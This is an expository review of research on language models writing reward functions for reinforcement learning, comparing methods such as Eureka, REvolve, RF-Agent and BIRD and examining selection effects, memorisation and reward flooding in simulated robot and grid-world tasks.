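A longer transcript for a similar task shows why a rise in fitness does not prove that an edit worked as intended. GPT-4 proposed a penalty for large angular velocities to encourage stable spinning, using the same faulty formula with a threshold of 5 and a steeper exponent. Fitness, measured in consecutive successes, rose from 9.29 to 10.43. But the new penalty is below 0.01 at any speed above 5.5, so the old and new rewards were nearly identical outside a narrow band. Eureka had also picked this result as the best of 16 candidates, each trained only once, so the improvement could easily have come from that selection.

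### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka, using a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. Nine were standard tasks from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of an environment in parallel. They included balancing a pole, walking on four legs and keeping a quadcopter hovering. The other 20 required a pair of robot hands to do things like throw and catch an object or unscrew a bottle cap. As in the Text2Reward experiments, the settings for PPO had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards.

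The headline result is that Eureka outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29 (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones). In the detailed results, though, these 24 are the tasks where Eureka did better than the human reward or about as well.

To compare tasks with different scales of fitness, the researchers used a normalised score:

(E − S) / |H − S|

E is the fitness reached with Eureka's reward, H with the human-written reward, and S with the fitness measure itself as the reward. A score of 1 means Eureka's reward matched the human-written one. The average normalised gain was 52%. Because a few scores were extremely high, the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. For example, one reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, which the limit reduces to 3.

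The fitness measures were often crude. In a task described as pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, success required only that the spout be close enough to the bucket, so a policy could succeed without pouring any water.

In Eureka's most striking demonstration, a simulated hand spins a pen between its fingers. The researchers trained the policy in two stages of their own design, using a reward the model had written. They first trained it to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Neither the first stage alone nor training from scratch on the full sequence produced even one complete cycle.

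Ma and colleagues also tested the method on a humanoid in MuJoCo to check that it did not depend on one simulator. The humanoid's observations there are one long list of numbers, with a comment explaining each entry. The policy trained with Eureka's reward ran at a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the policy trained with the official reward.

### Which parts of the system mattered

Eureka's first-round rewards, each the best of 16 candidates, were worse on average than the human ones, but later rounds produced rewards that were better. To test whether revision helped, the researchers compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. Two rounds gave better results on both sets of tasks, and the researchers concluded that the evolutionary search was indispensable. However, the comparison covers only the first 32 candidates of each run, and later studies have compared revision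 with independent drafts more closely, on equal budgets.

Some of the task descriptions also contained errors for the search to correct. The official text for DoorOpenInward describes closing an open door, and the text for DoorCloseInward describes opening a closed one. A model that followed these descriptions literally would have started by rewarding the wrong behaviour, and its main clues to the mistake would have been the task's name and the fitness scores.

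In another experiment, the model received only the fitness scores, without the summary of each component. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on the more complex robots. The number of candidates stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the content of the feedback matters. This comparison is also the only one that averaged the independent runs instead of taking the best one, so a single lucky run affects the result less.

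Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered performance, but the rewards still matched or beat the human ones on most of the Isaac tasks. This suggests that search can make up for a considerably weaker designer model. Search was not enough for the template method of Yu and colleagues, which Ma and colleagues ran with 16 drafts in each of five runs and with many fixed terms built from parts of the human rewards. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but it fell well behind on complex ones and did worse than Eureka's first round alone. Eureka's freedom to write new terms apparently made a large difference.

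The researchers also let Eureka start from a human-written reward. On every task they tried, the result was better than both the human reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that people are good at choosing which variables matter but less good at combining them.

In the kettle task, for example, the human-written reward penalised the distance between each hand and its handle, and added a bonus once both hands were close. The bonus was 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance between the spout and the bucket. It was negative when d was more than 0.25, so an agent lost reward for taking hold of both objects when they were too far apart. GPT-4 kept the same variables but changed the bonus to 1 − 2d, which stays positive up to 0.5, multiplied it by five and softened the distance penalties. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. GPT-4's explanation described the bonus as small and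 proposed increasing it when the kettle and bucket were closer. It did not mention that the bonus could turn negative, so the model may have fixed the problem without identifying it.

Eureka can also take written comments from a person in place of the automatic summary. Ma and colleagues used this to teach the humanoid a more natural run, with Eureka writing one draft of the reward per round. The first reward made the robot squat-jump. After one comment it waddled with its torso close to the ground, and after another it hopped on one foot. The next revision dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. Twenty students compared videos of the final policy and the best policy from the automatic version. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran more slowly and so had lower fitness. This supports the point in the outcome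 reading that a high score can miss what people want.

### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have known much about these tasks, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when the model's training data ended. The argument is strongest for the two-handed tasks. Pole-balancing and robot-walking tasks had been common in reinforcement learning research for years, as they acknowledge, so the model could have seen rewards for older versions.

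The Eureka paper tested whether Eureka's rewards were copies of the human-written ones. For each Isaac task, it scored every step of a policy's training with both Eureka's reward and the human one, then calculated the correlation between the scores. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. Direct copying would have produced strong correlations, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation for most of the results, though a model can still learn general habits of reward design from its training data.

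In a few cases the correlation was negative and Eureka's reward was better. The cabinet-opening reward had a correlation of −0.30. It contains the exponential of 20 times the drawer's opening, which is about 2,400 at the point that counts as success. The terms for reaching and gripping the handle never exceed 1, so nearly all of the incentive is to open the drawer. Such a steep curve can weaken the correlation between two rewards that rank every situation in the same order, but it cannot make that correlation negative, so these two rewards must have ranked some situations differently.

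Ma and colleagues interpret these cases as new design principles that may go against human intuition. That may be right for the cabinet, but it is less convincing for a hand-rotation reward with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. The reward's orientation term gives the same score to an exact match (q · g = 1) as to an orientation half a turn away (q · g = 0). This term seems at least as likely to be a mistake that training happened to tolerate as a discovery.

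In the transcript for the running humanoid, GPT-4's first reward function takes inputs called `death_cost` and `termination_height`, neither of which appears in the observation code published for that robot. The model may have received a fuller prompt in this experiment, or it may have drawn on similar code in its training data, but the transcript doesn't show which.

Several generations of language models have appeared since these experiments. Later researchers replaced Eureka's simple rule of keeping the best candidate with other search methods, and Wang and colleagues examined cases where model-written rewards fail.

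## How much comes from the model and how much from search

Even if only one in five of a designer model's drafts is good, the best of 16 independent drafts will be good about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). A good final reward function is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a single draft.

How much extra drafts help depends heavily on whether drafts succeed independently of each other. A success rate of one in five could mean that every task gets a few good drafts. It could also mean that the model gets every draft right on a fifth of the tasks and none right on the others. Then the best of 16 drafts would be good only 20% of the time, the same as a single draft. Real models presumably fall in between, because drafts written from the same prompt can share a misunderstanding.

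Random variation in training adds to the difficulty. Two policies trained on the same reward can end up with different fitness, and a search often trains only one policy per draft. If 16 drafts were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the top score would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winning draft will therefore tend to score lower when someone trains a new policy on it.

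The quality of a model's drafts can vary widely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a round of Eureka in which the model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight ran without errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

### What newer searches add

Eureka carries only the best reward function from each round into the next, so it loses good ideas in the others. REvolve, which Hazra and colleagues published in 2025, keeps a population of reward functions divided into groups called islands. The model writes a new reward function by altering one parent or combining several from the same island. The new function joins that island if its fitness is at least the island's average. In the original version, fitness comes from people who compare videos of the trained agents, but the experiments below use an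 automatic score.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, kept every reward in a tree. Each node holds a reward function, the model's description of the idea behind it and the training results. To decide which reward to build on, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · [ √( 2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child ) + v ]

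Q reflects the fitness of a reward and its descendants, and N counts visits to a node. The first term favours branches that have scored well, while the square root favours those with few visits. The last term, v, comes from the designer model's rating of how well the reward matches the way an expert would do the task. It helps early on, when nearly all fitness scores may be close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so the program gradually explores less. At the chosen node, the model follows one of five instructions: change the terms, change the numbers, borrow from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the path that led there, or write something with a different structure.

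The RF-Agent experiments vary both the search method and the model. Gao and colleagues gave each method 80 drafts per task on seven Isaac Gym tasks, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with the stronger GPT-4o. They set the sparse reward's score at 0 and the human-written reward's at 1.

Cabinet opening dominates the published averages. Policies trained with the human-written reward succeed at it 11% of the time, and those trained with the sparse reward 4%. The normalised score divides by the difference, which is only 0.07, so a perfect policy would score almost 14. The table therefore also gives averages without this task, calculated from the published results for each task.

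| Search | GPT-4o-mini, all tasks | GPT-4o-mini, no cabinet | GPT-4o, all tasks | GPT-4o, no cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.68 | 1.34 |

On the six tasks other than the cabinet, switching from Eureka to tree search improved the average score about as much as switching to the stronger model. With the weaker model, Eureka averaged 0.83 and tree search averaged 1.25, while Eureka with the stronger model averaged 1.19. Tree search helped the stronger model less, with an advantage over Eureka of 0.15, compared with 0.42 for the weaker model.

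Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, divided the work differently. In their system, URDP, the language model proposes the terms of a reward and a numerical optimiser sets most of the weights. They also measured how unusual each term is:

uncertainty = 1 − (drafts that contain a near-identical term / all drafts)

If 12 of 16 drafts reward holding the key, that term has an uncertainty of 0.25. URDP discards duplicate drafts before training and devotes more of its tuning to drafts with unusual terms. The optimiser fits a statistical model of how fitness depends on the weights, then uses it to choose the next weights to try.

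With DeepSeek-V3 as the designer model, agents trained with URDP's rewards had an average success rate of 67.5% on the 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka's on the same training budget. When Yang and colleagues had the language model, rather than the optimiser, tune the weights, results got worse on all three benchmarks. They also found that reward terms with an uncertainty above 0.9, which appear in fewer than one draft in ten, were often absent from human-written rewards, and that removing these terms lowered performance. A single draft would therefore probably miss some of the model's useful ideas.

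*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes individual reward terms reusable by keeping a pool of named modules, each a piece of code for one aspect of the task. The system builds each reward as a weighted sum of modules from the pool. A module's weight depends partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely the module's output followed performance in earlier training. If every new version of the pool does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

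Liu and colleagues report that MLREF's average score on the seven Isaac tasks is 25.2% above that of the best competing method. However, they normalised scores with the same human and sparse baselines as the RF-Agent study, so the cabinet task again dominates the average. Without that task, the averages calculated from their results are 1.64 for Eureka (the oldest method), 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average success rate, 0.708 against 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent, but it was best on only two of them.

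These results also conflict with the RF-Agent study, where Eureka reached less than half the success rate of the human-written reward on three of the same two-handed tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap. In the MLREF study, Eureka succeeded at the bottle cap task 99% of the time. The RF-Agent study used GPT-4o-mini for these tasks, while the MLREF study used the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two studies also trained the final policies differently, so the model may not explain the whole difference in results.

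Their ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, suggest that the model matters a great deal. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o reduced performance to 41% of the full system's average over three tasks. Removing the module pool reduced it to 73%, removing the measured weights to 64%, and removing the steps in which the model analyses the task and its feedback to 53%. With only three tasks and large differences between runs, the order of these figures is uncertain. The simplified versions also often selected rewards that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test, as expected when selection relies on noisy scores.

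### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers describes a new method that beats the older ones, usually with its own choice of model and budget. *A Bird's-Eye View* introduces the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which compares methods under more equal conditions. Researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh expressed 14 published methods as settings of a single program. Methods that make the same design choice run the same code for it, so a detail such as how a program breaks ties can't produce a difference between them.

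The researchers compared six of the 14. Five of them, Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and CARD, are supervised, meaning that they receive the benchmark score during the search. R* swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers, while CARD writes one reward per round. The sixth, RDA, is unsupervised and never receives the score. In the key-and-door room, a supervised search would receive the rate at which each trained agent reached the green square. RDA would instead show images of the agent's attempts to a vision-language model and ask how fully the agent had completed each part of the task.

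Some of what supervised search contributes can be knowledge from the human-written reward, even though the designer model never reads that reward's code. On three of the four task groups in BIRD, the supervised methods that rank candidates did so by how much of the human-written reward their policies collected.

The comparison covered 21 tasks: ten with a robot arm, five with simple simulated bodies, four in which a robot assists a person, and two with a humanoid. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD had five rounds of eight drafts, or 40 trained policies per search. The researchers repeated each search five or ten times. They used a modest training algorithm on the robot-arm and simple-body tasks because a stronger one solves several of the robot-arm tasks under almost any reasonable reward. High fitness on such a task would show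 very little about the model that wrote the reward.

REvolve did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA was ahead. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. The researchers attribute RDA's uneven results on the assistance and humanoid tasks to the difficulty of judging those tasks from images. It is much harder to see whether a robot has washed a patient properly than whether it has pressed a button.

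CARD trained only about a tenth as many policies as the other methods. It did worse, but by less than the researchers would have expected from that gap, so the other methods' extra drafts in each round apparently brought diminishing returns.

The equal budget affected some methods more than others. Eureka and REvolve had half as many drafts per round as in their published versions, and RF-Agent had five rounds instead of 11. RF-Agent's tree search presumably needs time to build a useful record of past attempts, so BIRD may understate how well it would do with a larger budget. The benchmark also doesn't include URDP, MLREF or the preference-based method described below, so claims about them still rest on the experiments in their own papers.

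### Thirty design choices and two recipes

The BIRD researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. They used nine tasks and measured the change in score relative to the usual variation between runs. Only four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the last four turns of the exchange in the model's prompt
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
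- using task success as the measure of fitness
- evaluating the saved copy of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, which may not be the final copy

The last two affect how the program judges policies and which ones it keeps. They can improve a search even if the model's drafts are no better.

Several choices that were central to earlier methods showed no clear benefit, including feedback on each component of the reward, a population of 16 surviving candidates, evolution on separate islands, and asking the model to describe its idea before writing the code. Gao and colleagues had found that removing this description lowered fitness by 18% on a task with a four-legged robot and 19% on one with a robot hand. Their test used GPT-4o-mini on two tasks, while BIRD used a far stronger model that may need less prompting to plan. Ma and colleagues had likewise found that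 Eureka did worse without its summaries of each reward component.

The other 26 choices may still be useful despite the BIRD result. With nine tasks and large differences between them, a small benefit would be easy to miss, and some choices may work only in combination. REvolve came out ahead as a complete method even though adding islands to other methods had no clear effect. But the BIRD result is a good reason to doubt that an improvement reported for one system will carry over to another.

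The researchers then built a method of their own by trial and error. They began with RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks that existing methods had not fully solved. The final version, ERA-U, made five additions to RDA:

- the model describes its idea before writing the code
- the program evaluates the policy copy that scored highest on its own reward
- the vision-language judge gives a continuous score, and gives it twice
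- the judge sees numerical information about the state as well as images
- the current best reward stays in place until another beats it

ERA-U improved on RDA's success rate by 0.21 on the four tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32. This figure also has a selection problem, because ERA-U was the best of 24 configurations. The previous version of the design had scored about the same as RDA, and ERA-U changed three things at once: it evaluated a different copy of the policy, no longer stopped training early, and used the full 40 training runs.

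The results on other tasks are more convincing. The researchers made a supervised version, ERA-S, by changing only the signal that ranks the candidates, without further tuning. In a ranking based on pairwise comparisons over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same when the researchers excluded every task they had used in development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. ERA-U never saw the benchmark score, so a search can work well without that source of human knowledge, at least when a vision-language model can judge the behaviour.

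### More feedback or more drafts

The BIRD researchers tested whether feedback adds anything beyond extra drafts. They ran Eureka on the ten robot-arm tasks with the same number of drafts, either spread over several rounds or written all at once.

With 80 drafts in total, feedback made no measurable difference. A single round without feedback had a success rate 0.01 higher than five rounds of 16 over all ten tasks (95% interval 0.00 to 0.02), and 0.04 higher on the three tasks that Eureka had not fully solved (interval −0.02 to 0.10). Ten rounds of eight did about as well as the single round.

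Feedback did seem to help when drafts were scarce. With only 16 drafts in total, how they were divided into rounds made no difference on seven tasks, but on opening a drawer, inserting a peg and picking up an object, a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. Feedback may therefore mainly reduce the number of drafts needed to find reward functions that a large enough sample would contain anyway.

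Earlier models may have depended more on feedback. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the designer model writes six reward functions per round for five rounds. After each round, a person watches videos of the six trained agents and picks the best and the worst. The model then reads the reward functions for those two agents, along with their training statistics and a record of earlier winners.

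In most of the ICPL experiments, which used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, a program picked the best and worst attempts by their benchmark scores, and the model never saw the scores. The results were similar to those of Eureka, which did show the model the scores. Knowing which attempts were best and worst was apparently about as useful as knowing the scores.

Yu and colleagues also tested 30 drafts without feedback. These did as well as ICPL on the three easiest of nine tasks and worse on the other six. With feedback, the four-legged robot scored 12.0 instead of 9.4, and one of the robot hands scored 13.2 instead of 9.5. But each figure is the best of five complete runs, and the standard deviations between runs were around 2, so luck could account for part of the difference.

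When real volunteers chose the videos, results on five tasks improved by an average of about 18% over drafts without feedback. Most of that gain came from a quadcopter task, where the average distance from the target fell from 0.041 to 0.018. The other four tasks improved by an average of about 9%. The volunteers worked with GPT-4o, but the scores for drafts without feedback match those from the GPT-4 experiment, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the volunteers' choices.

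A task with no benchmark score, making a humanoid jump like a real human, shows more clearly what people can contribute. Early rewards typically made the robot lift one leg and push off with the other. After feedback from volunteers, it lowered its upper body and jumped with both legs, and most of the people who compared the results preferred this version to one trained without feedback. The volunteers' choices gave the model information that was missing from the word "jump" about the kind of jump people wanted.

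### Why later rounds bring less

In BIRD's comparison, fitness gains shrank over the five rounds. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. A designer model working on the key-and-door room might change the key bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.25, without trying a different way to reward progress.

URDP's experiments support this explanation. When Yang and colleagues ran Eureka on the Isaac tasks, performance fell during the search on 23% of them. In three-quarters of those cases, the model had changed only the reward weights. Sometimes it went back and forth between the same few settings without making progress. The benchmark has only nine tasks, so these percentages probably describe few cases, but they fit the finding that a numerical optimiser sets weights better than a language model.

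BIRD also measured how the rewards changed, using a distance that ignores shaping terms with no effect on the best policy. The distance is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the human-written ones, while random rewards were 0.65 away.

Search improved the policies without bringing the generated rewards closer to the human-written ones. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance between them fell significantly from the first round to the last in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in ten. The correlation between closeness to the human-written reward and policy performance was near zero.

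### What a single draft contains

These distances also provide some evidence about drafts that no search has selected. CARD writes only one reward per round, so it can't pick the best of eight. Apart from a check against earlier attempts, its rewards go straight to training. On the robot-arm tasks, they were still about as close to the human-written rewards as Eureka's winners were. But on two of the simple-body tasks, CARD's first rewards were hardly closer than random ones.

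During part of ERA-U's development, the researchers checked before training whether each draft reward function gave a higher reward to an expert policy than to one that acted at random. All of the roughly 600 drafts passed. The check involved no selection, so this result can be credited to the model rather than to search. But the standard is low, and the button-pressing example shows that a draft can run without errors and still produce an agent that never succeeds.

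On familiar robot-arm tasks, a current model can usually write a reward that encourages roughly the right behavior on its first attempt. Search is more useful for finding which of several sensible rewards a particular algorithm can learn from. This depends on the algorithm as well as the task, and is hard to predict from the reward code. Weaker models needed more help, as the GPT-4o-mini results show.

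### Design or recall?

A first draft close to the human-written reward could also come from memory. The human-written rewards for these robot-arm tasks have been public for years, and the BIRD researchers acknowledge that their models may have seen information about the tasks.

This problem has grown since the Eureka experiments. Eureka's benchmarks are now old, and the training data of 2026 models may also include the rewards published with Eureka and its successors.

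Few of the experiments in this section try to separate designing a reward from recalling one. Gao and colleagues made the most direct attempt by inventing two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to lie on its back with its feet in the air in one task, and run to a checkpoint and back in the other. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewards.

| Source of the reward | Lie on back | Run and return |
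|---|---|---|
| Success signal alone | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Eureka | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| REvolve | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| RF-Agent | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The researchers conclude that model-written rewards generalise to new tasks. The run-and-return task supports this conclusion fairly well, because a reward for running forward would be wrong for half of it. The other task is not entirely new, since Xie and colleagues had trained a similar robot to lie down in 2023. In both tasks the robot and its physics were also familiar, so the model only had to handle a new goal. The rewards were found by searching over many drafts, so it is unclear how often a single draft would have worked.

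Yu and colleagues use their 30 drafts without feedback to check for memorisation. They reason that feedback would not have improved the results if the model had memorised the right rewards. The improvement makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing a complete, optimal reward on the harder tasks. The model could still have remembered most of the terms and used the feedback to adjust them.

Two of BIRD's 30 design choices come close to testing how much comes from the model and how much from search. One includes the environment's source code in the prompt, and the other renames the evaluation metric. Neither clearly improved performance, but the researchers were looking for improvements to the search. Several of their methods also replace the source code with a compact description that would still tell the model which variables matter, and renaming the metric leaves the names of the robot's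 parts and objects unchanged.

The results of renaming the variables themselves would be difficult to interpret. If `has_key` became `v3`, a model that relied on memory would probably do worse, but so would one that relied on the ordinary meaning of "key". Changing a rule while keeping the names would better distinguish memory from use of the source code. For example, the code for the key-and-door room could be changed so that the door opens only when the agent is not carrying the key. A model that reproduced the usual reward function from memory would still reward the agent for holding the key when it reached the door, while a model that worked from the code would not.

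## Where written rewards depart from the intended task

Suppose a designer model writes a reward for the key-and-door room that pays 0.1 on every step while the agent holds the key. The line looks reasonable, because the agent needs the key. But at a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that picks up the key and then wanders about can collect

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1 and ends the episode, so the agent stops earning reward for holding the key. A time limit makes little difference, because holding the key for 300 steps already gives a return of about 9.5. A good learning algorithm will therefore find the policy with the highest return, which is to keep the key and never reach the goal.

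A much smaller bonus can cause the same problem. An agent standing next to the goal can step onto it now, or wait one step and collect another bonus first. At this discount factor, each step of waiting reduces the value of the goal's reward by 1%, so any bonus above roughly 0.01 per step makes it worthwhile to keep waiting. The threshold is slightly higher in the actual room, where the goal's reward shrinks as time passes.

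Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding. One draft reward function that the model wrote for the eight-by-eight room gave 0.02 for every forward step, or up to 2 in total if the agent kept walking. The agent trained on it walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. This is a very simple form of reward hacking, since the agent earned a high reward without doing the task.

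Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but it doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. If the door is already open, a large bonus for the key could still send the agent on a pointless detour.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy the same

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids these problems. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. For each step from s to s′, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

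F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on where the episode starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

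In the key-and-door room, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent holds the key, 0.5 once the door is open, and 0 again at the end.

| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198 |
| Keep holding the key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002 |
| Drop the key | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Open the door | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295 |
| Reach the goal | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

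An agent that holds the key forever loses 0.002 per step, and the discounted sum of these losses is exactly the 0.198 it gained. Shaping still speeds up learning, because the agent gets a reward as soon as it picks up the key, and the losses that offset it come only later.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of shaping can give positive rewards for individual steps around a circle, though people sometimes describe it as giving nothing to an agent that goes round in circles. For example, if every state before the end has a potential of −10, an idle agent receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, the same reward as in the flooding example. A per-step reward does harm when the agent has to give it up by finishing, but here an agent that finishes receives the full 10 at once, so idling brings no advantage.

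*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every state where an episode can end, because no later step can subtract it. In the key-and-door room, this includes running out of time with the key in hand. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's converse, which says that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which adding it makes the best policy earn less in total than another policy. Such bonuses can still work in particular tasks, as the hand-written ones did in the eight-by-eight room.

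Arbitrary reward code is also hard to repair after it is written. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one group published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and that another group later showed the conversion can change the best policy. The second group proposed gradually reducing the shaping to zero by the end of training. An experimenter could also ask a designer model for Φ alone and compute F in fixed code. If the task already has a sound sparse reward, this would rule out flooding no matter what Φ the model wrote.

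### Finding and repairing faults in a grid world

Wang and colleagues placed no such restriction on the code. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write free-form rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks. The code could read the agent's position, what it was carrying, a short description of the latest event and the number of steps taken. It could also store information until the end of the episode, which made one-time bonuses possible.

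Single drafts often failed because of flooding. Others used the interface incorrectly. In MiniGrid, for instance, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some drafts treated the action numbers as directions, and some referred to variables that did not exist. A few drafts included bonuses too small to guide the agent.

To repair such faults, the researchers trained an agent on each draft for 500 episodes and had a program check the result. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program flagged possible reward hacking. If both numbers were below 0.1, it flagged that the shaping might be too weak. Haiku then received its old code, the numbers and the warning, and wrote a new version. After at most three such rounds, the researchers trained a new agent on the final reward for 3,000 episodes. They repeated the whole procedure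 with ten random seeds.

| Task | Sparse reward only | Single draft | After refinement | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key in rooms off a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (fetch a box from behind a locked door) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap (cross a strip of lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
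| FourRooms (find a goal in four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The model's rewards helped on the first three tasks, and refinement helped further. On the last two, agents did better without reward shaping. On two harder tasks, agents stayed below 1% under every condition.

In one published run in the eight-by-eight room, Haiku's first draft gave rewards of 0.2 for getting the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. The holding bonus could add up to 1, about as much as the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent succeeded 29% of the time in the short trial. The first revision replaced this bonus with a reward for moving further across the room, which raised success to 67%. The final version had no regular rewards for progress and penalised the agent for getting stuck. It reached 99% success in full training.

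Single drafts in this room averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so most must have worked almost perfectly or hardly at all. To find out whether the code or the training caused this variation, Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of five drafts with the same five random seeds, 25 runs in all. The choice of draft accounted for 96% of the variance (95% interval 66% to 100%) and the seed for almost none.

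The split between draft and seed was less clear on other tasks. On KeyCorridor, the draft accounted for half of the variance, with an interval from 0% to 90%. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the draft accounted for an estimated 7% and the seed for 30%, and the rest came from interactions between them or other noise. The draft that scores best in the eight-by-eight room is therefore usually a better reward, but the top score on the hopper may only reflect a lucky run.

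### What produced the improvement

Extra training does not explain the rise from 2.3% to 97.6%. Agents trained for 4,500 episodes, the most that refinement could use, reached 4.7% with the sparse reward and 57.9% with single, unrefined drafts of the reward function.

It is harder to tell how much the content of the feedback helped. Besides the warnings, the model's prompt contained a list of common mistakes: giving a bonus on every step, confusing action numbers with directions, and making bonuses too small. People had written the list, which was the same for every draft. The researchers therefore compared three kinds of feedback.

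| Feedback after each trial | Key, door and goal (8×8) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list recovered much of the improvement. The specific warnings added 10 and 16 points on average, but both intervals include zero, and much of the gap in the eight-by-eight room comes from a single run that ended at 1%.

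In a stricter test, the researchers put the list and a complete description of the interface in the prompt from the start. They compared agents trained on each first draft with agents trained on its refined version, and added two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Designer model | Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Key, door and goal (8×8) | 79.2% | 94.6% |
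| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | Key, door and goal (8×8) | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key, door and goal (8×8) | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is only weak evidence that refinement does nothing, because the test had little power. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten pairs improved and six were tied. With only four pairs that differ, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so the result could not have been significant however large the gains. The comparison does show that good instructions leave much less for refinement to improve. With the complete description, none of the accepted functions misused the interface, so the original prompt largely caused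 those errors.

Plain selection also did well. Haiku wrote two drafts and revised the better one twice without any warnings, and the program kept the best of the four versions. With the same number of model calls and training episodes as refinement, success averaged 98.4% in the eight-by-eight room and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages are higher than refinement's with the same prompt, though again the differences could be due to chance.

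The KeyCorridor result is especially fragile. A rerun of the standard procedure with five seeds averaged 55.2% success instead of 86.7%. Removing the text description of events raised success to 86.8%, apparently because the descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific rules. In another small test, removing the warning about reward hacking raised success from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had led the model to damage good rewards.

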